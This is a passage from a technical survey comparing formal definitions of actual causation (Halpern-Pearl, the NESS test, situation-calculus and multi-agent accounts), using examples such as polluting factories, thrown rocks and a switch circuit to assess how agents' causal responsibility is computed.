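The filter must still allow Suzy's throw to count as a cause, however. That verdict depends on a situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses for no reason, so someone has to rank a missed throw as normal enough and a vanished train as too strange. The ranking is reasonable, but the equations do not contain it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants causal verdicts to rest only on the rules and the trace. Sarmiento and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole family of definitions, which differ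 over what one may hold fixed. They regard choosing among these definitions as comparable to choosing a policy.

### How hard the definitions are to compute

A program that applies AC2 has to search for a suitable W, the set of variables to hold fixed. With 17 variables besides the outcome, there are 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, ways to sort them into candidate causes, members of W and the rest.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Under the modified definition, the evidence that a single event is a cause consists of W and the alternative value x′, and checking it takes one run of the equations. If the candidate is a set of events, the program must also establish AC3. A "no" answer to AC3 can be checked quickly, because the evidence is a smaller set that passes. Problems that combine the two kinds of check form the class D₁ᵖ. The earlier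 definitions are harder because their additional clause ranges over all subsets of variables, so even checking a proposed W can take a long search. Deciding causation under those definitions therefore falls into the higher classes Σ₂ᵖ and D₂ᵖ.

In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) determined the complexity of deciding causality under the updated Halpern-Pearl definition. The paper also reports earlier results by Eiter and Lukasiewicz for the original definition. Halpern proved the complexity results for the modified definition.

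| Version | Deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete if every variable has two values; Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015), single event | NP-complete |
| Modified (2015), any set of events | D₁ᵖ-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event, so checking AC3 takes no extra computation. Halpern showed in 2008 that a cause can include several events under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, sets of events matter in cases of duplication, because two simultaneous throws are a cause only as a pair. An agent that expects such cases cannot rely only on the single-event test, even though it takes less computation.

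These are worst cases, and finding causes is much easier in some models. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) gives algorithms that find causes in polynomial time when a model's dependencies form a suitable hierarchy and certain further conditions hold.

### Averaging instead of searching

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the exact search with random sampling. Halpern checks whether a dependence appears for at least one set W, while this framework measures how often it appears across randomly chosen sets W. The resulting score is called probabilistic causal impact (PCI).

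To score one variable, the program repeatedly draws a set of candidate causes that includes the variable, alternative values for those candidates, a set of other variables to hold fixed, and values for the model's random inputs. For each draw, it runs the model once with the candidates at their actual values and once with the alternatives, keeping the random inputs and the fixed variables the same in both runs. Under the simplest scoring rule, a draw counts as 1 if the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not the second, and 0 otherwise. The variable's score is the average over the draws, scaled by how often the candidate sets include the variable.

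The main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects women outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her a loan. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, since a man with bad credit would fail the check and a woman with good credit would never reach it. But if we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check, she would get the loan if she were a man, so her gender is the cause. In a random version, the bank checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, with a few exceptions to the outcome of the check. PCI then gives Alice's gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If we don't hold that variable fixed, her credit scores higher, with 0.240 against 0.210 for her gender.

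Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on an artificial model in which they knew the right answers. The model contained an overdetermined outcome, a preempted cause, a necessary and sufficient cause, and an irrelevant variable as a control. They made ten comparisons across two contrasting cases, such as whether the active cause scored higher than the preempted one. Judged against a threshold of about 0.151 that represents sampling noise, all ten came out as the theory of actual causation requires. The method can therefore tell these patterns apart in a model built to contain them, though ten comparisons on one model are a modest test.

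Urbaniak and colleagues also measured how far the method scales, with a limit of 60 minutes for each problem size. Exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables. PCI, in a form that checks only whether changing the cause removes the outcome, reached between 73 and 145 variables. They report that it identified causes correctly at least about 85 per cent of the time, but they give the range for this accuracy as up to 89 variables in one passage and up to about 60 in another. Sampling can miss a dependence that appears only for a few rare sets W, and they concede that in the worst case finding such a dependence takes as much computation as enumeration.

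A preempted cause normally keeps a positive score under PCI, a deliberate departure from Halpern. Suppose the rock example uses the settings from the bank example, with the two throws as candidates and "Billy's rock hits" as the only variable that the program may hold fixed. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw scores 1/2 and Billy's scores 1/3. Billy's throw gets credit because changing both throws together saves the bottle. When the rocks arrive together, each throw scores only 1/6. The scores rank the throws correctly within each story, but Billy's throw scores twice as much when his rock arrives too late as when it helps break the bottle. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold to decide which agents are causes would therefore risk blaming the preempted agent and clearing both of the simultaneous ones.

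## The NESS test in a language with simultaneous events

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions both rely on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Wright's NESS test needs only the conditions that actually held and the general laws that connect them. Sarmiento and colleagues chose it for this reason and adapted it to a language in which several events can happen in the same step.

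### From Mill to Wright

In 1748, David Hume gave two descriptions of a cause as if they were equivalent: things like the cause are always followed by things like the effect, and the effect would never have existed without the cause. The first led to regularity theories of causation, which include the NESS test, and the second led to the but-for test and its successors.

John Stuart Mill added that one kind of effect can have several distinct sets of conditions, each sufficient for it. Mill considered the whole set the cause, while J. L. Mackie counted each element as a cause. Mackie called such an element an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) calls Wright's test very similar to Mackie's and traces both to Hart and Honoré's work on causation in law.

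The medicine factory in the village story shows why the test requires only that a cause be a necessary element of a sufficient set. The factory's waste does no damage unless its treatment plant is out of order, so starting production is not sufficient for the harm. It is not necessary either, because the speaker factory could pollute the lake anyway. But starting production and the broken plant are sufficient together, and the broken plant would not be sufficient without the production.

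### What "sufficient" has to mean

In the sequential version, the medicine factory also started and its treatment plant was also broken. Under the model's rules, these two facts guarantee that the village ends up without water. If sufficiency means only this, the medicine factory passes the test, even though waste from speaker production had already put the lake over the threshold.

Preemption is the usual objection to the NESS test. *Arguing about causes in law* (Liepiņa, Sartor and Wyner, 2020) assesses three theories of causation, including the NESS test, and lists preemption among the situations that legal approaches often struggle with. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) illustrates the problem with two snipers. The first bullet kills the victim, and the second misses because he has collapsed. The second shot would have been enough to kill him, so a simple version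 of the test wrongly counts it as a cause.

Wright answers this by requiring causal sufficiency. A set of conditions is causally sufficient for an outcome only if it fully satisfies the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is that outcome. When a chain of laws links the cause to the outcome, each law's "if" part must be fully satisfied. In the sequential version, the chain from the medicine factory breaks at the lake, because the medicine waste never took the lake over the threshold.

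The answer works only if the laws describe the process in enough detail. Suppose the modeller writes a single law under which medicine waste and a broken treatment plant leave the village without water. Both conditions hold and no intermediate step is missing, so the medicine factory again counts as a cause.

Causal laws also have a direction, which logical deduction lacks. Suppose the lake is above the threshold and there is no speaker waste. One can deduce that there is medicine waste, but those two facts did not produce it.

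Defining causes in terms of causal laws can be criticised as circular. This objection would be serious if Wright were trying to explain causation in terms of something else, but the test uses general laws to settle a particular case, such as which factory deprived the village of water on Tuesday. Beckers points out that Judea Pearl's structural equations also encode mechanisms that their user already takes to be causal. Pearl had criticised the NESS idea for relying on logical necessity and sufficiency, and causal sufficiency was meant to answer that criticism. In practice, someone building an agent has to supply correct laws, whether they use the NESS test or the counterfactual definitions.

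### Events, triggers and priorities

In the language of Sarmiento and colleagues, Sₜ is the state at step t and Eₜ is the set of events at that step. Every event has a precondition, which may contain "and" and "or"; a list of effects, which may contain only "and"; and a triggering condition. For an exogenous event, the triggering condition is the same as the precondition. For an action, it also includes the agent's decision, or manipulation by another agent.

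Two events interfere if they would give the same fluent opposite values, as when one agent opens a valve while another closes it. The modeller can rank such events, and the lower-ranked one then does not occur in that step. The modeller can also leave the two valve actions unranked, in which case the update rule applies whichever one changes the valve's current position, so an open valve closes and a closed valve opens.

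The rule for moving from one state to the next uses actual effects:

- actualEff(E, S) is the set of conditions that are effects of at least one event in E and do not already hold in S.
- Sₜ₊₁ is Sₜ with the conditions in actualEff(Eₜ, Sₜ) added and their opposites removed.

The initial state also needs causes, so the language adds artificial events at step −1, one for each condition that holds at the start. One of these events stands for whatever broke the medicine factory's treatment plant before the story began.

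The modeller supplies a context, which contains the rules, the initial state and the priorities, and a scenario, which lists the actions agents take at each step. A program can compute the whole trace from these. Both versions of the factory story use the same context, and their scenarios differ only in when the medicine factory starts. This is an advantage over the five-variable model of Suzy and Billy, in which the modeller had to change an equation to make the rocks arrive together.

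### Tracing a condition back to actions

Sarmiento and colleagues define three causal relations, each building on the one before. A direct NESS-cause explains why a condition held at a given step, for example why the discharge's triggering condition held at step 1. One finds direct NESS-causes as follows:

1. Choose a set of basic facts (fluents or their negations) that is sufficient for the condition and contains nothing superfluous. Sarmiento and colleagues call this set the backing.
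2. Divide the backing by the steps at which its facts became true. For each of those steps, find a set of events whose effects were enough to make that part of the backing true, again with nothing superfluous.
3. Check that each fact remained true from then until the step in question.

The events found in this way form a sufficient set of direct NESS-causes. A condition can have several such sets, and an event is a direct NESS-cause if it belongs to at least one.

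The second instruction solves the problem of duplication. An event has to be necessary only within its own set, so other events in the same step do not disqualify it. If two agents switch on the same light at the same moment, each action forms a sufficient set by itself.

A direct NESS-cause is often an exogenous event, which is of little use for judging agents. To find a NESS-cause, one replaces the exogenous event with the causes of its triggering condition and repeats this as needed. Tracing stops at an agent's action, because the agent chose it, or at the artificial events before step 0.

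These two relations connect events to conditions, while actual causation, as the paper defines it, connects two events. One event is an actual cause of another if it is a NESS-cause of the other's triggering condition. The speaker factory's start is thus an actual cause of the water plant's failure and a NESS-cause of the village having no water.

| Tracing back from | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
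|---|---|---|
| no water at step 3 | water plant fails at step 2 | water plant fails at step 2 |
| lake above the threshold at step 2 | discharge at step 1 | discharge at step 1 |
| condition for the discharge at step 1 | speaker waste is enough; so is medicine waste with a broken treatment plant | only speaker waste is present |
| what made that condition true | speaker factory's start; medicine factory's start together with the earlier breakdown | speaker factory's start |

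Both factories are therefore causes in the simultaneous version, but only the speaker factory is a cause in the sequential one, because the later discharge of medicine waste has no actual effect.

A factory that acts later can still be a cause under this definition. Suppose both factories store their waste behind a closed gate, and the discharge occurs only when someone opens it. The speaker waste arrives first, but both kinds are there when the gate opens, so each backing is complete and both factories are causes. Sarmiento and colleagues accept the same result for an electrical circuit with switches in parallel. They say that giving weight to the earlier act belongs to Wright's proximate-cause inquiry.

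### A mistake in the worked example

For the simultaneous version, Sarmiento and colleagues print a single sufficient set containing both factories' starts and the broken treatment plant. This conflicts with their definition of a direct NESS-cause, since a backing may not contain anything superfluous. The speaker waste satisfies the discharge's condition alone, and the medicine waste does so together with the broken plant. There should be two sets:

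- {speaker factory starts}
- {medicine factory starts, treatment plant already broken}

In the circuit example, they list such sets separately and then take their union, which is what the definition requires.

(Read to the letter, the definition would also accept the medicine factory's start without the broken plant. It doesn't forbid assigning a fact that was already true to a later step, together with a fact that became true then. In their proofs, Sarmiento and colleagues date each fact to the step that made it true, and the two sets above follow that reading.)

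The mistake doesn't change which events are causes, because the union of the two sets has the same three members. But the printed set would be correct for a different scenario, in which each factory supplies half of the pollution needed and the discharge does harm only if both have started. A reader would conclude that either factory could have prevented the harm to the village by not starting.

It also affects what the paper calls a set of decisional causes, a set made up only of agents' actions. Sarmiento and colleagues call the three-part set the closest one can get to a decisional set here. If the sets are separated, the speaker factory's start is a decisional set by itself.

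### The program

Sarmiento and colleagues implemented the definitions in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer writes rules such as "A holds if B and C hold and D cannot be shown", and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules and include only facts the rules support. They chose answer set programming partly because it can handle the contradictions between norms that they expect in ethical reasoning.

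The program belongs to ACE (Action–Causality–Ethics), their modular framework for applying ethical principles. ACE continues the work of Berreby and colleagues, who also used answer set programming. Its modules include an event motor, which computes the trace, and a causal motor, which derives the causes. A new problem needs a new context and scenario, but both motors stay the same.

The causal motor needs only a few kinds of rule. An event that makes a fact true is a direct NESS-cause of that fact, and remains one as long as the fact persists. A cause of one part of an "and" condition is a cause of the whole condition when it holds. A cause of one alternative in an "or" condition is a cause of the whole condition if that alternative holds. Whatever causes the triggering condition of an exogenous event also causes that event and its effects.

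Persistence applies only to basic facts. Suppose someone removes the speaker waste in the same step that the medicine waste appears. The discharge's condition remains true, but the speaker factory is no longer a reason why it is true. If causes also persisted for "or" conditions, the program would still list the speaker factory as a cause.

None of these rules searches through imagined situations. The program therefore does not have to look for variables to hold fixed, a search that makes the Halpern–Pearl definitions computationally demanding. However, Sarmiento and colleagues report no running times.

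They prove three theorems, one for each causal relation, showing that the program is sound (every cause it derives is a cause under the definition) and complete (it derives every such cause). Both results require conditions to be written as a list of alternatives without redundancy. If a modeller wrote the discharge's condition as "speaker waste, or speaker waste and rain", the program would count whatever caused the rain as a cause, although the definition excludes it. The theorem on actual causes is narrower than its wording suggests, because its proof and the corresponding rule both assume that the effect is an exogenous event.

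The theorems concern single pairs of cause and effect, and the program does not output sufficient sets. For the simultaneous version, the program therefore lists the same three causes as it would if each factory had supplied half the pollution. Telling these cases apart requires inspecting the triggering condition or running the event motor again without one of the factories. The theorems also cannot show that the modeller described the lake correctly.

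Anyone who reuses the code should check the input for the sequential version. As printed in the appendix, it starts the medicine factory at step 0 and the speaker factory at step 1, so the program would identify only the medicine factory as the cause.

### What the language leaves out

The effects of a set of events are the union of each event's effects. Two actions together cannot have an effect that neither has alone, so the modeller must represent a joint result through extra fluents and an exogenous event. This is easy when each factory supplies half of the pollution. Starting each factory produces a different kind of waste, and a harmful discharge requires both kinds.

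Applying the definition takes more work when the two actions have to coincide. Suppose a vault opens only if two guards turn their keys in the same step. If turning a key makes "this key is turned" true, that fact persists, and the vault will open even if the second guard arrives an hour later. The modeller can prevent this by adding exogenous events that turn each key back in the next step. The definition then correctly places both guards in one sufficient set, but only because the modeller has added a mechanism that may not be in the story.

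An event's effects also cannot depend on the state in which it occurs, so in the village model the condition about the broken treatment plant applies to the discharge, not to the medicine factory's start. Sarmiento and colleagues left out conditional effects for implementation reasons, and note that known methods can translate them into the language. The language also assumes a deterministic world, and a program needs a full description of the initial state to compute the trace.

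Because tracing stops at an agent's action, the definition misses influence between agents. If the owner of the speaker factory threatens the medicine factory's operator into starting production, the definition counts the operator's act as a cause but not the threat. An action's triggering condition can represent manipulation, but the causal motor traces only the triggers of exogenous events. Sarmiento and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which someone forgets to close a door and a burglar walks in. They say the forgetful person enabled the burglary but was not an actual cause of it, and suggest defining "enables" by tracing an action's preconditions instead of its triggering condition. They leave enabling and preventing events to future work.

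The NESS test has the same problem as the Halpern–Pearl definition with the engineer who switches a train onto the right-hand track. Suppose the model has a separate exogenous event for each track. The train's trip along the right-hand track causes its arrival, and that trip occurred because the switch pointed right, so the engineer's action is a NESS-cause of the arrival. The test reaches this odd conclusion using only what actually happened, without holding any variable fixed. The action is no longer a NESS-cause if the model instead has one event for "the train passes the junction", whichever way the switch points.

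### Two versions without time steps

Bochman's *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* formalised the NESS test in the causal calculus, a logic whose rules have the form "A causes B". Beckers used structural equations instead. Wright is sceptical of structural equations because they are associated with counterfactual theories, but Beckers argues that each equation can be read as a set of Wright's causal laws.

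To compare them on the factories, let S and M mean that the speaker and medicine factories start. Let SL and ML mean that the speaker or medicine waste takes the lake over the threshold, and let N mean that the village has no water. The treatment plant is broken throughout. The sequential version then has three equations:

- SL = S
- ML = M and not SL
- N = SL or ML

In the simultaneous version, the middle equation becomes ML = M.

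Bochman translates the equations into separate rules and keeps only the active ones, whose conditions all hold in the actual world. A fact is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome follows under the active rules from that fact together with some set of other actual facts, but not from that set alone. In the sequential version, the rules "S causes SL" and "SL causes N" are active, so the speaker factory is a cause. The rule from M to ML requires SL to be false, so it is inactive, and the medicine factory is not a cause. In the simultaneous version, the rules for both factories are active, so both factories are causes.

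Bochman allows only basic facts and their negations as conditions in a rule, because allowing disjunctions would let irrelevant facts pass any version of the test. Suppose a red boat is on the lake when the speaker factory starts. The statement "either the boat is not red or the speaker factory started" is then true. It guarantees pollution only when combined with the fact that the boat is red. If such statements were allowed as conditions, the boat's colour would therefore be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Sarmiento and colleagues exclude this by building backings from basic facts.

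The verdict can still depend on how the modeller writes the rules. Bochman shows how to describe preemption without variables such as SL and ML. For the factories, the rules would be "S causes N" and "M without S causes N". Without the condition "without S", they would describe duplication. As with the rocks, a single equation, here N = S or M, cannot distinguish the two cases. Bochman's rules can, but to write them the modeller must already know which factory's waste arrived first. The language of Sarmiento and colleagues, by contrast, takes the order from the scenario.

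In Beckers's version, a set of actual values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. A variable's value is a direct NESS-cause if it belongs to such a set and the rest of the set is not sufficient. A value is a NESS-cause if a chain of direct NESS-causes connects it to the outcome along a path of variables. For example, the speaker factory causes the loss of water through the path S, SL, N.

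Differences appear if the speaker factory never starts and the medicine factory pollutes the lake alone. Under the equation "ML = M and not SL", the absence of speaker waste is a necessary element of the set of conditions that was sufficient for ML, so the speaker factory's failure to start counts as a cause of the village's loss.

Bochman accepts the corresponding verdict that when an assassin refrains from poisoning the victim and his backup does so instead, the assassin's restraint is a cause of the death. He notes that under Halpern's modified definition the restraint is not a cause, but becomes one once the model includes an intermediate event, such as the victim drinking the poisoned coffee. In a similar case with two snipers, Beckers finds it obvious that the one who held his fire is not responsible.

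He therefore adds a counterfactual condition and calls the result CNESS. A NESS-cause along some path is a CNESS-cause only if the variable had an alternative value that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or a part of it. The speaker factory's failure to start causes the loss along the path S, SL, ML, N. But if the factory had started, it would have caused the loss along S, SL, N, which is part of that path, so the failure to start is not a CNESS-cause.

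| Definition | Both start together | Speaker factory starts first | Speaker factory never starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmiento and colleagues | both factories | speaker factory | medicine factory |
| Bochman | both factories | speaker factory | medicine factory; speaker factory's failure to start |
| Beckers, NESS | both factories | speaker factory | medicine factory; speaker factory's failure to start |
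| Beckers, CNESS | both factories | speaker factory | medicine factory |

(The table leaves out the broken treatment plant, which only Sarmiento and colleagues' model represents explicitly.)

Sarmiento and colleagues do not need a counterfactual condition to avoid the verdict about the failure to start. In their model, the discharge of medicine waste does not require the absence of speaker waste, because the rule about actual effects already handles waste that arrives too late. But Beckers's additional condition does not help with the railway switch. If the model has a separate variable for each track, the path through the left-hand track is not part of the path through the right-hand one, and flipping the switch is still a cause of the train's arrival.

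## Histories written as a sequence of single actions

Sarmiento and colleagues' definition allows several events to share a step in a trace. They set out to improve on an older definition, from Batusov and Soutchanski's *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (2018), which requires a history in which actions happen strictly one at a time. The older definition uses the situation calculus, a logic of action dating from 1969, in which a situation is a history of actions. The history begins at an initial situation, S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. The modeller states when each action is possible and, for each fluent, writes a rule that specifies exactly which actions make it true or false, and under what conditions.

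### Working back from the outcome

To find the causes of an outcome φ, one starts at the end of the history and works backwards:

1. Action a, performed in situation s′, is the direct cause of φ if φ is false in s′ and true in every later situation up to the end of the history.
2. Now take the condition that had to hold in s′ for a to be possible and for φ to hold after it. Whatever caused that condition, in the shorter history that ends at s′, is also a cause of φ.

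Batusov and Soutchanski search for causes in shorter and shorter histories until the remaining condition was true from the start. They attribute that condition to an unknowable cause hidden in the initial situation, and they call the actions found along the way achievement causes.

In the sequential version of the village story, the speaker factory starts, the discharge occurs, the medicine factory starts, and then the water plant fails. The village loses its water when the plant fails, so the failure is the direct cause. The plant could fail only because the discharge had put the lake above the threshold. The discharge required either speaker waste alone or medicine waste together with a broken treatment plant. The start of the speaker factory met that condition, and nothing had to hold before the factory could start, so the search for causes ends there. The medicine factory is not a cause,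 because it started after the discharge.

Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, restate the definition and apply it to a robot that can hold one block at a time. Dropping a block breaks it only if it is fragile, and quenching a block (cooling it rapidly) makes it fragile. The robot starts out holding block 1. It drops block 1, quenches block 1, quenches block 2, picks up block 1 and drops it again, and this time the block breaks. The last drop is the direct cause. Quenching block 1 and picking it up are also causes, because the last drop could break the block only if it was fragile and in the robot's hand. The first drop is a cause too, because the robot could pick up block 1 only with an empty hand, but quenching block 2 is not a cause.

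The inclusion of the first drop is debatable, because picking the block up again undoes it. If the robot had kept hold of block 1, quenched it and then let go, the block would still have broken. The definition explains how this history led to the outcome, regardless of whether a shorter one would have done the same.

Khan and Lespérance restated it so that a formula within the logic could express that an agent knows what caused something. This isn't possible when the condition in step 2 is computed as Batusov and Soutchanski do it, by rewriting formulas from outside the logic. In Karimian and colleagues' version, the condition is itself a formula, "a is possible, and φ holds after a".

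### What a history adds to the equations

In a structural equation model, "the speaker factory starts" and "the speaker factory does not start" are two values of one variable, and either value can be a cause. In the situation calculus, only an action in the history can be a cause. So if the medicine factory alone pollutes the lake, the speaker factory's failure to start cannot be a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski also count an assassin who poisons a man's coffee as a cause of the man's death even though a backup was ready to do it, because the backup did nothing.

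The history also records which act came first, so the modeller doesn't have to write an equation to make Billy's rock hit only if Suzy's has not, and a program doesn't have to search for variables to hold fixed. Outcomes can also include "some" and "all". If a robot moves a block from the table onto a second block and then onto a third, the first move caused the block to be on some block, even in a world with infinitely many blocks.

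Batusov and Soutchanski also avoid the odd verdict that the railway engineer causes the train's arrival, because their model has a single event for passing the junction. For the train to end up on one of the two tracks, the switch had to be either set or not set. This condition is always true, so nothing caused it. If each track has its own event, the engineer again counts as a cause, as with the NESS test.

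They claim that the engineer's flip also doesn't count as a cause when the equations have one variable per track, both under Halpern's modified definition and under their own translation of the equations. This looks like a mistake, because the flip does count as a cause under Halpern's definition in such a model unless one also ranks situations by how normal they are. In the translation, one can't compute the value for the chosen track before the value of the switch, so the switch is a cause there too.

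### Putting simultaneous acts in order

When two acts happen together, the modeller has to list one first. In Batusov and Soutchanski's example, either a dropped match or a lightning strike is enough to start a forest fire. The causes are then the outbreak of fire and whichever of the two events comes first in the history.

The same happens to the factories when both start at once. The modeller has to list either the speaker factory or the medicine factory first, and whichever comes first counts as the only one that deprived the village of water, so an arbitrary choice of order turns duplication into preemption.

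(Batusov and Soutchanski also require natural events to occur as soon as their conditions hold. Read strictly, this puts the discharge and the plant's failure before the second factory's start, whether that factory started in the same instant or hours later. The two versions of the story then have the same history.)

They concede that this "may seem like a limitation", but reply that one can find every relevant event by considering all the histories that fit the story. A theorem gives this reply some support. They translate a structural equation model into the situation calculus, where actions compute the variables one by one, and consider every possible order of these actions. Under Halpern's modified definition, a variable's value is a cause by itself if and only if it is among the achievement causes in every order, and part of a cause if and only if it is among them in at least one. In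 the forest fire example, the match and the lightning each appear in two of the four possible orders, so each is part of a cause.

Going through all the orders also gives the right answer for the simultaneous factories, but ten simultaneous acts have 3,628,800 orders. A program must also swap only simultaneous acts, and a bare list of actions doesn't record whether the two factories started together or one came first. If the program swaps their starts regardless, it counts a preempted factory as part of the cause.

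### The circuit

Trying every order can still miss a cause, as an example from Sarmiento and colleagues shows. The example is an electrical circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Three parallel switches connect a power source to a man strapped to electrodes, who gets a shock if the power is on and at least one switch is closed. At the start, switch 1 is closed, switches 2 and 3 are open, and the power is off. At step 0, one person opens switch 1 while another closes switch 2. At step 1, a third person closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the power.

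Turning on the power is the direct cause of the shock in every order. At least one switch had to be closed beforehand. If "open 1" comes before "close 2" in the list, all three switches are open until switch 2 is closed, so closing switch 2 is a cause. If "close 2" comes first, at least one switch has been closed since the initial situation, so closing switch 2 is not an achievement cause. Closing switch 3 is never an achievement cause, because switch 2 is already closed by then.

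Both lists include a state that never occurred. In one, all the switches are open between the two actions, and in the other, switches 1 and 2 are both closed. In the actual trace, a state with only switch 1 closed is followed directly by one with only switch 2 closed.

Batusov and Soutchanski have a second category, maintenance causes, for actions that protect an existing result against a threat. For example, closing switch 2 just before someone opens switch 1 keeps at least one switch closed. Under their wider account, the person at switch 2 can therefore count as a cause in either order, but whether that person brought about the condition or preserved it depends on the order in which the modeller listed the actions. Khan and Lespérance leave out maintenance causes for simplicity.

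Sarmiento and colleagues set switch 3 aside. As they read the method, it gives two achievement causes, the power and whatever had originally closed switch 1, and the closing of switch 2 is a maintenance cause. They reject this result because switch 1 was open when the current flowed. Their objection is good, but it applies only when "close 2" comes first.

Under their own NESS definition, the causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. The achievement causes collected from all the orders include only closing switch 2 and turning on the power. Leaving out switch 3 is defensible, since switch 2 was closed a step earlier and would have been enough. But whether closing switch 2 counts as a cause depends on the order in which the actions are listed, and that is much harder to defend.

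Allowing simultaneous actions would not be enough to fix this. In the actual trace, at least one switch is closed in every state, so the condition never goes from false to true and closing switch 2 would not be an achievement cause. Under the NESS definition, closing switch 2 is a cause because it made a particular fact true (switch 2 is closed), whereas Batusov and Soutchanski look for what made the whole "or" condition true.

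### A bowl of soup

With the circuit, every order at least ends in the right state. This is not true of a stock example from research on concurrent actions, in which a full bowl of soup spills if someone lifts only one side, but not if both sides are lifted together. If two people lift it together, the soup stays in, but in a history that puts one lift before the other, it spills.

Whether "lift left" or "lift right" comes first, the soup spills before anyone lifts the other side. Neither order gives a history in which the bowl is up and the soup is still in it, so even considering both orders leaves no history in which to look for the causes of that outcome.

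The modeller could replace the two actions with a single one, "lift both sides". That works when one person lifts with two hands, but with two people it hides who did what, which a judge would want to know if one of them had let go.

The language of Sarmiento and colleagues can represent the case with three events. Two are lifts, each of which raises one side, and the third is an exogenous spill that occurs if one side is up and the other is down. When both lifts happen in the same step, both sides are up in the next state and the spill never occurs. Tracing back from "both sides are up" then gives one sufficient set containing both lifts.

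Batusov and Soutchanski acknowledged that their histories were too simple, writing that a broader definition of actual cause needs theories with explicit time and concurrent actions. They also wrote that some of the philosophers' examples "sound deceptively simple". Karimian and colleagues, who extend the approach to joint moves, add that with several agents, a sequence of single actions can describe only turn-based games.

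### Two other accounts

*Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change* (LeBlanc, 2018) uses an action language instead of the situation calculus and sorts causes by what they contributed. A transition event takes the world from a state without the outcome to a state with it. Supporting events come earlier, and they supply parts of the outcome that the transition event did not or make the transition event possible or effective. If Suzy loads a gun and shoots a turkey, the shot is the transition event and the loading is a supporting event.

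An event can count as a transition event even if its outcome doesn't last. If someone opens a valve, closes it and opens it again, both openings are transition events for "the valve is open", whereas Batusov and Soutchanski count only the last opening as the direct cause. LeBlanc's 2018 definitions allow only one event per step, so simultaneous acts have to be put in some order. Later work on the framework also covers compound events, in which several simple events occur together.

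In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) go back to asking what would have happened otherwise. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. First, the outcome must hold when the stretch ends and stay true from then on. Second, the outcome must not hold at the end of the remaining history if one deletes the stretch and any later actions that become impossible without it.

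Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome is that it is holding at least one of them. Deleting the first action doesn't change the outcome, because the robot still picks up D, so Liu and Belle's definition counts both actions together as the cause. They admit that some will find this counterintuitive. When either of two competing actions is enough, the definition ignores their order and includes both, which is the opposite mistake to Batusov and Soutchanski's. It treats simultaneous throws at a bottle as a joint cause, as Halpern's modified definition does, but it also treats Suzy's throw and Billy's late one as a joint cause.

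Liu and Belle also describe a case in which their definition counts only part of a process as a cause. Object C is fragile and D is not. The robot picks up C and drops it, then picks up D, quenches it and drops it, and the outcome is that at least one of them is broken. The cause is picking up C, dropping it and picking up D. Picking up D counts because the robot could not have quenched or dropped D without doing so. Using opening stretches of a history as causes creates another problem, because they include everything that happened early on. If the robot picks up D before it picks up and drops C, then picking up D is part of the cause of C's breaking.

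Their histories are also sequences of single actions, so the circuit again has to go in some order:

| Order of the four actions | Batusov and Soutchanski: achievement causes | Liu and Belle: actions in the cause |
|---|---|---|
| open 1, close 2, close 3, power on | close 2, power on | all four |
| close 2, open 1, close 3, power on | power on | all four |
| open 1, close 2, power on, close 3 | close 2, power on | open 1, close 2, power on |
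| close 2, open 1, power on, close 3 | power on | close 2, open 1, power on |

Under Liu and Belle's definition, the verdict on switch 2 no longer depends on the order of the actions, but the verdict on switch 3 does. The person who opened switch 1 is always part of the cause of the shock, even though theirs was the only action that worked against it.

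## Joint moves by several agents

A history made of single actions cannot describe two people lifting a bowl of soup together, because one person always lifts first and the soup spills. Karimian and colleagues (2025) solve this in the situation calculus. Their histories are still sequences of actions, but the only kind of action is a tick, which contains one move from every agent. The agents see the current state and all earlier moves, but choose without knowing what the others are choosing in the same tick. A tick is possible only if every move in it is legal for the agent who makes it.

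The rule for a fluent can include any combination of moves. For the bowl, the modeller can write that the soup spills if exactly one person lifts, and that the bowl rises with the soup still in it if both do. The effect of one person's lifting then depends on whether the other person lifts too.

### Replacing moves with "wait"

Karimian and colleagues first apply the definition for single actions to whole ticks. They find the tick that made the outcome true and work backwards through the conditions it needed. This identifies the right moments, but a tick contains every agent's moves, including irrelevant ones.

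The method finds the moves that mattered by replacing some moves with "wait", which is always legal and changes nothing. A set of moves is sufficient if the outcome still comes about when every other agent waits in that tick, and remains true when the later ticks follow as they actually did. Only sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set count as causes. Each cause becomes the end of its own chain, and the search continues backwards from there.

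(As printed, the formula for sufficiency does not require the imagined history to include the reduced tick, so a tick in which everybody waits would pass. The explanation in words does include this requirement.)

In their version of the Suzy and Billy story, Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one.

| Step | Suzy | Billy | In the first chain | In the second chain |
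|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up both her stones | does something else | Suzy's pick-up | |
| 1 | throws | picks up his stone | Suzy's throw | Billy's pick-up |
| 2 | does something else | does something else | | |
| 3 | throws | throws | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |

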